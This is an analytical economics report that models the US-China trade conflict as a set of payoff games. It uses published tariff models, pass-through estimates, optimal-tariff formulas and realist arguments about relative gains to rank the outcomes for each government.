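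Suppose that the American government most wants to impose tariffs without Chinese retaliation. Its second choice is an open Chinese market with low tariffs on both sides, and it would rather fight a trade war than return to the policies of 2017. If mutual cooperation means an open Chinese market, the government prefers R to P and has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If mutual cooperation means the policies of 2017, the same preferences put P above R, and the government is in deadlock. Beijing would then see its own offer to return to 2017 as mutual cooperation, but Washington would see it as a request to accept the sucker's payoff again.

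WTO rules are probably the best available neutral starting point for tariffs, where the commitments are precise, but they are much less useful for informal pressure on companies. Both countries agreed to the rules, and the WTO has ruled on parts of the dispute. In 2011, its Appellate Body sided with China in a case about whether Chinese state-owned companies broke the rules on subsidies. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade*, the Trump administration apparently thought it unnecessary to go to the WTO first in the technology case, and USTR's report didn't discuss the point.

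The current truce is a third possible starting point, and it has the same difficulty. Trump said when he met Xi in November 2026 that their new Board of Trade had brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship" (Renshaw and Singh, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*, 2026), so he doesn't regard the old relationship as mutual cooperation. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026).

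The Chinese government is watching American plans to impose new Section 301 tariffs in place of tariffs that courts have struck down. USTR has proposed a rate of 20 percent for China, which would raise the total tariff on some products above 40 percent. An American official can therefore say that China has already broken the truce, while a Chinese official can say that the United States is about to break it.

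Economists can avoid some of this confusion by stating the baseline for each number. *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* (2026), for example, uses a model of the American economy in January 2025 to measure changes relative to the tariffs of 2016, and treats free trade as a separate scenario.

### What two published models assume

Löchel and Tang model economic relations as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and military relations as a game of chicken. They took the two games from Yin and Hamilton's *The Conundrum of US-China Trade Relations Through Game Theory Modelling* (2018), which applies both to trade.

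Their matrix for economic relations starts with T = 6, R = 5 and S = −6.8, numbers they call arbitrary. The payoff for mutual defection, P, isn't fixed, because mutual defection leads to the military game. In that game, each side gets 0 if both back down and −10 if neither does. If only one backs down, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. If the players expect at least one side to back down, P is between −1 and 1 and the economic game is a prisoner's dilemma. If they expect neither side to back down, P is −10, which is below S, and the economic game becomes chicken.

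Löchel and Tang later adjust the payoffs to fit events, which changes China's game from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken. For September 2018 they give China −20 for mutual defection, so its payoffs rank 6 > 5 > −6.8 > −20. They give the United States −6 for mutual defection, so it still has a prisoner's dilemma. China should therefore give way, and they point to the truce of December 2018, when China promised to buy more American goods, though they acknowledge that the trade war soon resumed.

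In the technology game, China is assumed to gain twice as much as the United States from mutual cooperation. This doubles China's payoff for mutual cooperation (R) to 10 but leaves its payoff for defecting while the United States cooperates (T) at 6. China's ranking becomes 10 > 6 > −3 > −10, which is a stag hunt. Doubling T as well, to 12, would restore the prisoner's dilemma.

Their starting point is closer to the Chinese one. The United States defects by imposing tariffs in 2018, and China retaliates. They don't count the joint-venture rules as a move. But they describe American defection as including reducing dependence on the other country, and by that definition China arguably defected first. Its "Made in China 2025" programme, which they describe as part of its drive for self-reliance, dates from 2015.

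*Modeling the US-China trade conflict* (Zhang and Chang, 2020) starts from the American view of the dispute. The United States wins if it forces China to change its trade and technology policies, and loses if China keeps them or makes them more aggressive. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses. Fighting also has costs, so the final payoffs need not add up to zero. But a change in Chinese policy can't benefit both countries, which rules out most economic arguments for opening a market. The Chinese government denies this premise, calling the relationship "by no means a zero-sum game" in its 2018 white paper.

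They report that China has a best strategy, keeping its policies as they are, and that the United States has none. To see where this comes from, let u be the value to the United States of winning, and let c be what it loses under existing Chinese policies. Let α be the probability that the United States wins, K China's economic capability, and I a function for how strongly China retaliates. If China keeps its policies, the expected American net gain from fighting is

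E = α[u − K·I(u) + c] + (1 − α)K·I(c).

Zhang and Chang assume that each extra unit of u provokes retaliation costing more than one unit, so E falls as u rises. They allow any u greater than 0 and no larger than c. This range has no smallest value, so E has no maximum.

For example, let α = 0.6, K = 20, c = 1 and I(u) = 0.4u. Then E = 3.8 − 4.2u. Forcing the largest possible change on China (u = 1) gives −0.4, while u = 0.1 gives 3.38 and u = 0.01 gives about 3.76. The United States can get as close as it likes to 3.8 without reaching it, so it has no best strategy. If u could be 0, its best strategy would be to demand nothing.

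China's expected gain also falls as its own win gets larger, but its range includes the lower endpoint, where its policies stay as they are. Zhang and Chang find a best strategy for China but not for the United States only because they use ≤ for China's lower endpoint and < for the American one. Swapping the signs would reverse the result. Zhang and Chang's practical advice, that the United States does better by coercing China less, still holds after this correction, but it follows almost directly from the assumption about retaliation.

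The model also has the strange feature that losing brings the United States a benefit. Because I is an odd function, meaning that I(−u) = −I(u), the cost of retaliation becomes negative when the United States loses. This benefit accounts for 3.2 of the 3.8 in the example. If retaliation cost the United States the same amount whether it won or lost, the best it could expect would be −2.6, and it would do better not to fight.

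A paper's formula can also conflict with its description of the game. In *Can APEC Bridge the Divide?*, Phijaisanit (2024) says that the rivalry resembles a prisoner's dilemma and gives a condition for lasting cooperation. The condition compares the payoff from mutual cooperation (R) with the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (T), after multiplying both by the same discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much later payoffs count today. The discount factors cancel and leave R > T, which is false in every prisoner's dilemma. A condition for repeated play has to compare the one-time gain from defecting with the losses in later rounds.

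### A checklist for a US-China matrix

- **Players:** Who is choosing, a country, an administration or a group inside it? Could a third country's response change either player's ranking?
- **Moves:** What exactly counts as defecting, and at what tariff rate? Does a government defect by keeping any restriction, or only by adding one?
- **Visibility:** Can the other side observe the move, or does it have to guess from trade figures or factory use?
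- **Starting point:** Which real situation, in which year, is in the cell for mutual cooperation? Does the game stay the same if the other government chooses that situation?
- **Ranking:** Does T > R > P > S hold for each player separately, including after any adjustment to the numbers?
- **Sensitivity:** Where does each number come from, and would changing just one of them produce a different game?

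## Filling in the payoffs for tariffs

Economists have estimated several of the payoffs in a US-China tariff game. They usually measure welfare, meaning how much a country's households can afford to consume, and leave out political aims such as saving jobs in particular regions. T is the change in a country's welfare when it imposes a tariff and the other doesn't respond, and P is the change when both impose tariffs.

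On this measure, T > R means that a country can make itself richer by taxing its own imports. Its own buyers pay more, but foreign sellers may bear part of the tariff by lowering their prices to keep some of their customers.

### How a tariff can raise national income

Suppose a country imports 100 units of a good at $100 each, and its government imposes a 20 percent tariff. Foreign sellers cut their price to $95. Buyers pay $95 plus a $19 tariff, or $114 per unit, and import 80 units instead of 100.

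The country now pays foreigners $5 less for each of the 80 units, which saves it $400. Economists call this an improvement in its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. The country also gives up 20 units that its buyers valued at between $100 and $114, an average of about $7 more than the old price. This distortion loss is $140, so the net gain is $260.

This calculation counts the government's tariff revenue as national income. Buyers lose $1,260 and the government collects $1,520, so households gain overall only if the government spends the revenue on them or cuts other taxes.

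The result depends on pass-through, the share of the tariff that shows up as a higher price for buyers. Here buyers pay $14 of the $19 tariff, so pass-through is about 74 percent. If foreign sellers instead keep their price at $100, pass-through is 100 percent and buyers pay $120. If demand responds to price as before, with imports falling by 20 units for every $14 increase in price, imports fall by almost 29 units, to about 71. The country saves nothing on the units it still buys, and the distortion loss is about $286.

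Ossa and Redding (2026) explain in *The Economics of Tariffs* that a country too small to affect world prices always faces full pass-through, so a tariff can only make it poorer. The United States and China are both large enough that either could gain from a tariff.

### When both countries impose the tariff

Sellers in the partner country lose $400 on the 80 units they still sell and about $50 of profit on the 20 units they no longer sell. Their total loss of about $450 is larger than the $260 gained by the country that imposes the tariff.

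Suppose that two identical countries each import 100 units from the other on these terms. In dollars, the payoffs are:

| Identical countries | Column has no tariff | Column has a 20% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Row has no tariff | 0, 0 | −450, 260 |
| Row has a 20% tariff | 260, −450 | −190, −190 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, since 260 > 0 > −190 > −450. Each government gains $260 by imposing a tariff whatever the other does, so both impose one and end up $190 worse off than with no tariffs. Ossa and Redding describe trade wars between large countries in the same way. When every country imposes tariffs, the terms-of-trade gains roughly cancel out and the distortion losses remain. They interpret the WTO's rules on reciprocity and non-discrimination as a way for countries to escape the dilemma.

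### Johnson's rule for the optimal tariff

If supply and demand in the example are linear, the best tariff for a government with these payoffs is about 21 percent, and a tariff above about 44 percent leaves the country worse off than no tariff.

In 1953, the economist Harry Johnson derived a general rule that the optimal tariff is 1 divided by the elasticity of foreign supply. This elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity foreigners sell when their price changes by 1 percent. In the example, it is about 4.8 at the optimal tariff, and 1/4.8 is about 21 percent. If foreign sellers would rather stop selling than cut their price, the elasticity is infinite and the optimal tariff is zero.

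Pujolas and Rossbach (2024), in *Trade Wars with Trade Deficits*, show what determines this elasticity when there are only two countries, each making one good. With balanced trade and no tariff in the partner country, the optimal tariff is

t = 1 / (λ(σ − 1)).

Here λ is the share of the partner's spending that goes to its own goods, and σ measures how readily the partner's buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods when relative prices change. Those buyers matter because a country pays for its imports with exports. If they can easily do without the exports, the country can't improve its terms much by taxing trade.

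The formula is very sensitive to σ. If λ is 0.9, the optimal tariff is 12 percent when σ is 10, 28 percent when σ is 5, and 74 percent when σ is 2.5.

### An estimate for the United States and China

Pujolas and Rossbach also built a much larger model to compute optimal tariffs between the United States and China. It has 18 regions and 22 goods-producing sectors. It also includes services, but governments can't charge tariffs on them. Firms buy inputs from one another, so a tariff on steel also makes machinery more expensive. The model reproduces the trade flows and tariffs of 2014 and calculates wages, prices and consumption under different tariffs.

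Finding the best tariffs is hard because each government can choose a different rate for each sector. Even with only ten possible rates per sector, a government would have 10²² schedules to choose from. Pujolas and Rossbach therefore used a genetic algorithm, which tries a batch of schedules, keeps the best one and uses it to generate the next batch. They found the best American schedule given China's existing tariffs, then the best Chinese schedule given the new American tariffs, and continued in turn until neither country could gain by changing its tariffs, which is a Nash equilibrium. To check the result, they tried every rate from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 0.01 for one sector at a time, which took 110,000 runs of the model. No change made the country that imposed it better off.

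They did this from two starting points, the actual tariffs of 2014 and a hypothetical world with no tariffs anywhere. These are the changes in welfare, in percent:

| Payoff | US, from free trade | China, from free trade | US, from 2014 tariffs | China, from 2014 tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.039 | not reported | 0.025 | not reported |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | −0.003 | −0.132 | 0.008 | −0.138 |
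| S | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

China very likely has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma from either starting point, even though some of the numbers are missing. The tariffs behind P are each country's best reply to the other's, so a country that dropped its own tariffs while the other kept them would do worse. This puts S below P for both countries. For China's T, Pujolas and Rossbach report a number only from a smaller model with three goods sectors. In that model, China gains 0.019 percent from tariffs that the United States doesn't answer and loses 0.306 percent in a mutual tariff war.

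The American ranking depends on the starting point. Measured from free trade, the United States gains from tariffs that go unanswered and loses slightly in a mutual tariff war, so it has a prisoner's dilemma. Measured from the tariffs of 2014, it gains either way, so it has deadlock. (This assumes that S is below R, which should hold because higher Chinese tariffs hurt American exporters.)

The difference arises because the tariffs of 2014 were unequal. China charged an average of about 10 percent on American goods, and the United States charged about 3 percent on Chinese goods. In the mutual tariff war, the averages are about 17 percent for China and 10 percent for the United States. If the only choices were the 2014 tariffs and the tariff war, an American president would choose the war and a Chinese president would choose the 2014 tariffs. With the United States in deadlock and China in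 a prisoner's dilemma, no outcome is better for both than mutual tariffs.

China could change this by cutting its own tariffs first. Pujolas and Rossbach calculate that if China reduced its 2014 tariffs on American goods by 59 percent, the United States would be indifferent between that arrangement and a tariff war. The tariff on American motor vehicles, for example, would fall from 13.5 to 5.5 percent. China would still be 0.087 percent better off than in the war.

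The American loss that separates the prisoner's dilemma from deadlock is only 0.003 percent, which in an economy of about $30 trillion is about $900 million a year, or less than $3 per person. The loss also appears in only one of the four versions of the model that Pujolas and Rossbach tried. When they left out services, trade in inputs, or both, the United States gained slightly from a mutual tariff war even compared with free trade, which would mean deadlock from both starting points. The full version is more realistic, but I would not put much weight on the sign of such a small number.

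The estimate of China's loss is more robust, since China loses in all four versions. In *A Quantitative Analysis of the US–China Trade Tension*, Ning, Qin and Ma (2025) find a loss of similar size using a different experiment. In their model, a 30 percent increase in American tariffs reduces Chinese welfare by 0.131 percent, which is an estimate of China's sucker's payoff. They find that China could reduce the loss to 0.059 percent by removing tariffs on trade with the other members of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among Asian and Pacific countries. China could do that whether or not it retaliated against the United States, so the option doesn't determine whether it should retaliate.

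### Why the trade deficit matters

The United States buys far more goods from China than it sells there. Ning and colleagues put American imports from China at $505.4 billion in 2017 and Chinese imports from the United States at $153.9 billion, about 30 percent as much.

Suppose that in the earlier example the United States still imports 100 units from China, but China imports only 30 from the United States, with the same prices and tariff rates. China's tariff now brings China $78 instead of $260 and costs American exporters $135 instead of $450.

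| Unequal trade | China has no tariff | China has a 20% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| US has no tariff | 0, 0 | −135, 78 |
| US has a 20% tariff | 260, −450 | 125, −372 |

The American payoffs are now 260 > 125 > 0 > −135, which is deadlock. The Chinese payoffs are 78 > 0 > −372 > −450, which is still a prisoner's dilemma. In this simple example, the United States prefers a tariff war to free trade whenever Chinese imports are less than about 58 percent of American imports.

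A deficit also raises the optimal tariff itself. In the two-country model of Pujolas and Rossbach, let X be the country's exports, M its imports and D the deficit, all by value, and let t₂ be the partner's tariff. The country's optimal tariff is then

t₁ = 1 / (λ[(σ(1 + t₂) − 1)X/M − D/M]).

With λ = 0.9, σ = 5 and no tariff in the partner country, the optimal tariff is 28 percent if trade is balanced and about 40 percent if exports cover only three quarters of imports. A tariff in the partner country lowers the optimal tariff, for example from 28 to about 22 percent if the partner's tariff is 20 percent and trade is balanced.

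To see how much this matters for the United States and China, Pujolas and Rossbach adjusted the large model so that trade between the two countries was balanced. Measured from 2014 tariffs, the American result in a mutual tariff war fell from a gain of 0.008 percent to a loss of 0.053 percent. When they also removed every country's overall deficit or surplus, the loss was 0.019 percent. With balanced bilateral trade, the United States therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma from both starting points. Removing only the overall imbalances left the United States with a gain of 0.011 percent, so the American deadlock comes from the deficit with China in particular.

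The model takes each country's overall deficit as given, so it can't show that tariffs will shrink deficits. It also doesn't show that deficits are good for a country. It shows only that a country that buys more than it sells has more imports to tax and fewer exports for its partner to tax in return.

### Why other models give much higher optimal tariffs

The optimal US tariffs in Pujolas and Rossbach's model average about 10 percent, while a 2014 paper by Ralph Ossa puts optimal tariffs above 60 percent. The trade elasticity accounts for part of the difference. In the two-country formula, lowering σ from 5 to 2.5 more than doubles the optimal tariff, and economists disagree about which values are right. Elasticity estimates based on a few months of trade also tend to be lower than those based on several years, because buyers need time to find new suppliers.

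Pujolas and Rossbach's later paper, *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism*, instead attributes most of the gap to a tariff's effects on the wider economy and on third countries. When they ignored those effects, they also got much higher rates. One likely reason is that China can sell to other countries what it no longer sells to the United States, so an American tariff on China alone can't push Chinese prices down very far. Consistent with this, the model's best uniform American tariff without retaliation is 9 percent on China alone but 15.7 percent on every country at once.

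A higher optimal tariff makes a prisoner's dilemma between similar countries more severe, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains more from an unanswered tariff, and both lose more if everyone imposes one. Lashkaripour (2020), in *The Cost of a Global Tariff War*, estimates that a tariff war among all countries would reduce the average country's real GDP by 2.8 percent, far more than the estimates for a war between the United States and China alone. Small countries that rely on imported inputs would lose the most. Estonia, for example, would lose about 10 percent. Lashkaripour also warns that many models combine most of the world into a single "rest of the world" with one tariff policy, which exaggerates the losses because the combined country has more market power than its members do.

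Pujolas and Rossbach's 2026 model also gives a clearer American ranking than their 2024 one. Compared with free trade between the two countries, the United States would gain $33.0 billion a year from a 9 percent tariff that China didn't answer. If China matched the tariff, nearly all of the possible gain would disappear, and at higher rates the United States would lose heavily. If China imposed its own best tariff and the United States did nothing, the United States would be worse off than under free trade. It could recover part of that loss by raising its own tariffs. The American ranking, now including the missing S, is therefore T > R > P > S, a prisoner's dilemma. When they measured from the tariffs of January 2025 instead, the United States again came out slightly ahead.

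### The tariffs that the governments actually chose

All of these rankings assume that a government which defects chooses the tariffs that are best for its economy. The real tariffs look different.

Pujolas and Rossbach put the tariff increases of 2018–19 into their 2024 model. In the model, the American tariffs reduce American welfare by 0.003 percent if China does nothing and by 0.004 percent if it retaliates. With these tariffs as the American move, T is below R, so the United States had no temptation to defect in terms of national income. The American increases were not concentrated in the same sectors as the model's recommended increases, and the correlation between the two was −0.09. China's correlation was 0.29, which is higher but still weak.

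China's payoffs for the same tariffs were an income loss of 0.009 percent if it didn't retaliate and 0.008 percent if it did. Retaliating was therefore slightly better, but the difference is so small that income alone can hardly explain why China retaliated.

The tariffs of 2025 were much higher. *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* puts the average American tariff on Chinese goods at 42.2 percent in January 2026. In its model, revenue from taxing Chinese goods peaks at a rate of 26 percent. Even at that rate, and with no Chinese response, the United States would be $14.3 billion worse off than under free trade with China. Lowering the tariff from 42 percent would raise both welfare and revenue. Pujolas and Rossbach estimate that the tariffs between the two countries cost the United States $159.0 billion and China $262.3 billion, compared with the tariffs of 2016.

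In these models, the United States may have an incentive to impose a modest tariff, but the tariffs it actually imposed on China would leave it worse off even if China never retaliated. Only the modest tariff therefore fits a prisoner's dilemma.

### Who paid the tariffs

Economists can measure how foreign sellers respond to a tariff, rather than only assume a response in their models, because American customs data record the value and quantity of each product imported from each country every month.

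Early studies of the 2018–19 tariffs found complete pass-through, meaning that American buyers paid the whole tariff and Chinese sellers didn't lower their prices. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, used later data and estimated pass-through at 87 percent. For the 2025 tariffs they estimated 90 percent, so foreign sellers absorbed about a tenth.

They compared price changes for products whose tariffs rose more with those for products whose tariffs rose less, using about 1.2 million quarterly observations. The result falls to 80 percent with a stricter control for changes within each exporting country, and it is close to 100 percent for price changes over a month or a year. Three other teams that studied the 2025 tariffs found 90, 94 and 96 percent. The customs data give average prices per unit, so if importers switch to cheaper models of the same product, it can look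 as if sellers have cut their prices.

These figures are for prices at the border. Retail prices rise by less because the cost of the imported good is only part of the retail price. A study of five American retailers found that by early September 2025 their prices had risen by about 20 percent of the tariff increase. If the cost of the imported good is a fifth of the retail price, a rise of that size is still full pass-through.

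China's tariffs seem to work the same way. Ning and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chinese importers bore the whole cost of China's retaliation. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found no sign that American exporters lowered their prices in response to the retaliatory tariffs of 2025. For 2018–19, one of their methods shows no price cuts, while another shows American export prices about 5 percent lower a year after China and other countries retaliated.

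### Full pass-through gives a harmony game

If pass-through is complete and nothing else changes, neither country can gain from a tariff. In the earlier example, a 20 percent tariff with full pass-through cost the country that imposed it $286. Let L be the cost to that country of the other's tariff, for example because its exporters sell less. With two identical countries, the payoffs are:

| Full pass-through | Column has no tariff | Column has a 20% tariff |
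|---|---|---|
| Row has no tariff | 0, 0 | −L, −286 |
| Row has a 20% tariff | −286, −L | −286 − L, −286 − L |

A country is $286 better off without its own tariff, whatever the other country does. R is greater than T and S is greater than P, so this is a harmony game, no matter how large L is. This is the argument for unilateral free trade again, now supported by measured prices.

The measurements suggest that pass-through is high but perhaps not complete, and incomplete pass-through can change the game. If foreign sellers respond to the 20 percent tariff by cutting their price from $100 to $98, buyers pay $117.60, which makes pass-through about 90 percent. Imports fall to about 75 units. The country saves about $150 on those units but has a distortion loss of about $221, so it is about $70 worse off. With the same supply and demand, a tariff of about 7 percent would make it about $37 better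 off. At about 90 percent pass-through, the payoffs therefore give a harmony game when the tariff is 20 percent and a prisoner's dilemma when it is 7 percent.

Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal also directly estimated how much the price of a country's exports to the United States falls when it sells less there. For 2025, they found that a 1 percent fall in quantity reduces the price by about 0.06 percent, with a standard error of 0.05. Johnson's rule then gives an optimal tariff of about 6 percent, though an optimal tariff of zero is also consistent with the data. The average American tariff on Chinese goods in December 2025 was 31.7 percent, based on the duties importers actually paid.

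### A gain that these measurements could miss

A country can gain from a tariff even with full pass-through to import prices, because its terms of trade can also improve through higher export prices. When a tariff makes American buyers switch from Chinese to American goods, demand for American workers rises. If this raises American wages and prices compared with those abroad, foreigners pay more for American exports. In Lashkaripour's model, each country's export prices depend on its wages. With wages held fixed, buyers pay the whole tariff, but a country can still gain if the tariff raises its wages relative to those in other countries.

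Studies that compare products with one another can't detect this. If American wages rise, the prices of all American goods rise together, and a comparison between goods with high and low tariffs shows no difference. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal therefore put the measured responses into a model of the whole economy and solved it twice. The first time, they assumed that the prices of American exports and imports, before tariffs, stayed fixed. The second time, they let them adjust. These are the effects of the 2025 tariffs, including the retaliation that took place, as a percentage of American GDP:

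| Effect | Fixed prices | Adjusting prices |
|---|---|---|
| Higher import prices | −0.85 | −0.88 |
| Higher domestic prices | −1.69 | −5.01 |
| Wages and profits | 1.37 | 5.16 |
| Tariff revenue | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Total | −0.13 | 0.10 |

The first four rows don't add up exactly to the total because the effects interact. The total is small in both cases, between a loss of about $38 billion and a gain of about $29 billion, because buyers' large losses are roughly offset by gains to the government and to workers and owners in protected industries. If workers can move between industries, the range widens to between −0.50 and 0.28 percent.

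The type of game depends on which column is right. If prices adjust, the United States gains 0.10 percent from the actual tariffs, when few countries other than China retaliated, but loses 0.34 percent if every country retaliates in kind. That fits T > R > P, as in a prisoner's dilemma, although the other player is the rest of the world, not China alone. If prices are fixed, the United States loses from its own tariffs, as in a harmony game.

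If prices adjust, industries with more protection from tariffs should have raised their producer and export prices by more than others. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found no sign of this, but even the model with adjusting prices predicts only a weak relationship for the 2025 tariffs, so the test can't rule that model out. They suggest that wages may need more time to respond. The dollar also fell sharply in 2025, whereas models in which tariffs improve the terms of trade predict that it would rise. The fall is evidence against a large American gain, but it isn't conclusive, since investors may have sold dollars for reasons unrelated to tariffs.

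Other economists have found somewhat larger gains. *Making America Great Again?* (Ignatenko, Lashkaripour and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the tariffs announced in April 2025 could bring the United States a modest long-run gain if no country retaliated and the government used the revenue to cut income taxes. Most effects that these models omit would probably make the results worse. For example, tariffs make imported machinery more expensive, which reduces investment. A study that Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal cite found that a permanent trade war reduces American consumption at least twice as much when the model includes this effect.

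Foreigners also hold American assets worth about 200 percent of GDP. If tariffs raise American prices relative to foreign ones, the United States has to give up more real goods and services to pay the returns on those assets. In the model with adjusting prices, American producer prices rise by 4.3 percent. With a return of 4 percent a year, the extra cost is 2 × 0.04 × 4.3, or about 0.34 percent of GDP a year. That is more than three times the gain of 0.10 percent, so T may still be below R even if the terms of trade improve.

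## Adding rivalry and domestic politics to the payoffs

If the two governments' tariffs lowered national income even in the country that imposed them, the governments either miscalculated or wanted something besides income. They may have wanted to make the rival lose or to please voters and industries at home. Either aim can change how a government ranks the four outcomes.

### Counting the rival's losses

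Realist political scientists start from the fact that no authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself and watch how strong the others become. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that a state may therefore turn down a deal that would make it much richer if it expects its partner to gain more. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. The Open University applies the idea to China and the United States, either of which might give up economic growth or gains from trade because it worries about the other's security position.

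A simple way to write this is

U = own change − k × rival's change.

If k is 0, the government cares only about its own country. If k is 1, it values a dollar lost by the rival as much as a dollar gained at home.

Grieco's own formula is slightly different. It subtracts a coefficient, which he calls k and this report calls g, times the gap between the partner's payoff and the state's own. A state with payoff V and a partner with payoff W then has utility V − g(W − V). Dividing this by 1 + g leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged and gives V − [g/(1 + g)]W. His g therefore corresponds to a k of g/(1 + g), which is always below 1. This means Grieco's state always values a dollar of its own gains more than a dollar of the rival's losses, however much it dislikes falling behind.

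Grieco's formula takes a state's own gain and subtracts g times the amount by which its partner gains more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that this is milder than Grieco's verbal argument. In his example, a deal brings a state 25 units and its partner 60. The verbal argument implies that the state refuses, because its partner gains more. But with a g of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without the deal. A state may resent how much an ally gains from an alliance but still join the alliance to avoid being destroyed. A payoff matrix avoids this problem because it includes the payoffs of the alternatives.

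### How rivalry changes the game

Suppose a harmony game has payoffs R = 4, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, where the numbers are amounts and not only ranks, and each player subtracts k times the other's payoff from its own. When one player gets T the other gets S, so T becomes 3 − 2k and S becomes 2 − 3k. When both make the same move they get the same payoff, so R becomes 4 − 4k and P becomes 1 − k.

| Payoff | k = 0.25 | k = 0.75 | k = 1.25 |
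|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| P | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| S | 1.25 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| Game | Harmony game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |

Rivalry makes defecting against a cooperator more attractive because defecting opens a gap in the defector's favour. In this example the harmony game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once k passes 0.5, and deadlock once k passes 1. Two governments that would both lose income by imposing tariffs could still be in a prisoner's dilemma if each values the other's losses enough. This matters for the US-China case because measurements of who paid the tariffs point towards a harmony game when only income counts.

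If the players start in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, they remain in one for any k below 1. The temptation to defect grows, but both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

### How much rivalry a tariff war needs

Welfare estimates from Pujolas and Rossbach's trade model can be used to calculate how large k, the weight a government puts on the other country's loss, must be for that government to prefer a tariff war. Compared with free trade, a mutual tariff war changes American welfare by −0.003 percent and Chinese welfare by −0.132 percent. The American government prefers the war if −0.003 + 0.132k is above zero, so its k must be above about 0.02. The Chinese government prefers it if −0.132 + 0.003k is above zero, so its k must be above 44. Pujolas and Rossbach don't make this calculation themselves.

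An American government willing to give up 0.03 percent of its own country's consumption to reduce China's by 1 percent would therefore already be in deadlock. China's payoffs would still be those of a prisoner's dilemma, and no outcome would be better for both than mutual tariffs. A k of 44 is also impossible in Grieco's formula, which lowers China's payoff from the war even further because China loses more than its rival.

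These thresholds are approximate because the published losses are rounded. A loss of 0.003 percent could be anything from 0.0025 to 0.0035 percent, so the American threshold lies between about 0.019 and 0.027 and the Chinese one between about 38 and 53. The thresholds also depend on the units, because each percentage is a share of that country's own consumption. If American consumption is twice as large as Chinese consumption, measuring the payoffs in dollars changes the thresholds to about 0.05 for the United States and 22 for China. The American loss was close enough to zero to change sign in simpler versions of the model, so the safest conclusion is that a very small k is enough for the United States.

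The same calculation works for other tariff wars:

| Tariff war | US loss | China's loss | k above which the US prefers it | k above which China prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tariffs, against free trade | 0.003% | 0.132% | 0.02 | 44 |
| Same, if US-China trade were balanced | 0.094% | 0.019% | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Increases of 2018–19, against 2014 tariffs | 0.004% | 0.008% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Tariffs of January 2026, against 2016 tariffs | $159.0 billion | $262.3 billion | 0.61 | 1.65 |

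The second row shows that the American advantage comes from the trade imbalance. If trade between the two countries were balanced, China would need only a little rivalry to prefer a trade war. The last row uses the dollar losses from *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism*, so the two countries' losses can be compared directly. An American government would have to value each dollar of Chinese losses at more than 61 cents to prefer the tariffs of January 2026 to those of 2016.

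In every row, China's threshold is the reciprocal of the American one. When a war makes both countries poorer, both governments can prefer it only if the product of their k values exceeds 1. Rivalry alone can therefore produce mutual deadlock only if at least one government gives more weight to the other country's losses than to its own gains.

Rivalry also helps explain the tariffs of 2018. In the model, the American tariff increases cost the United States 0.003 percent and China 0.009 percent if China does not respond, so an American government with a k above about a third would have had a reason to impose them. That government would face a prisoner's dilemma if its k were between a third and a half, and deadlock if its k were higher. Both thresholds are approximate because the figures are rounded.

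### Whether a government has reason to care

Nothing so far explains why k should be large. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states and help justify treating international politics as a prisoner's dilemma. But he found that they matter much less if the original game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and even less with more than two competitors.

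Whether a state accepts a deal can depend on how many rivals it has. Suppose a trade deal brings the United States 2 and China 3. If China is its only rival and k is 1, the United States refuses, since 2 − 3 is negative. If it has ten rivals and divides the same concern equally among them, China's gain counts for only 0.3, so the United States accepts. Refusing deals would also leave it behind any rivals that kept trading with one another.

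How far this applies depends on whom Washington regards as a rival. Washington should mind China's gains from a deal less if it worries about the European Union and Japan as economic competitors. The two-state case fits better if it worries about one country overtaking it as the leading power.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, asked what a state would do with a relative gain. In his 1991 model, states care only about their own wealth, but they can attack each other. If the cost of fighting is low enough, a state that gains more from trade can use the advantage to attack later, so its partner refuses the deal. If fighting costs too much to be worthwhile, both states accept the deal even when one gains more. Concern for relative gains then depends on military conditions and is not a fixed preference.

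On this view, k should differ between goods. China would find it hard to turn gains from selling furniture into a military threat, so k should be close to zero for furniture and higher for advanced chips. Nuclear weapons also make a large war between the two countries extremely destructive, which should lower k for ordinary trade. Powell's kind of rivalry is therefore a weak justification for a tariff on nearly everything China sells.

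Grieco rejected both replies. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), he argued that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist case instead of confronting it, and that Powell leaves out other reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps. Snidal answered with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed. It remains unclear what besides military danger could make a government care about gaps, and for the United States that is the important question. Status is an obvious candidate, but it can't be measured from the military balance.

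### Who wins and loses at home

Trade makes a country richer on average but hurts some of its people. As Ossa and Redding explain, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but they usually don't. Industries that compete with imports then have a reason to organise and lobby for tariffs, at the expense of consumers, who rarely organise.

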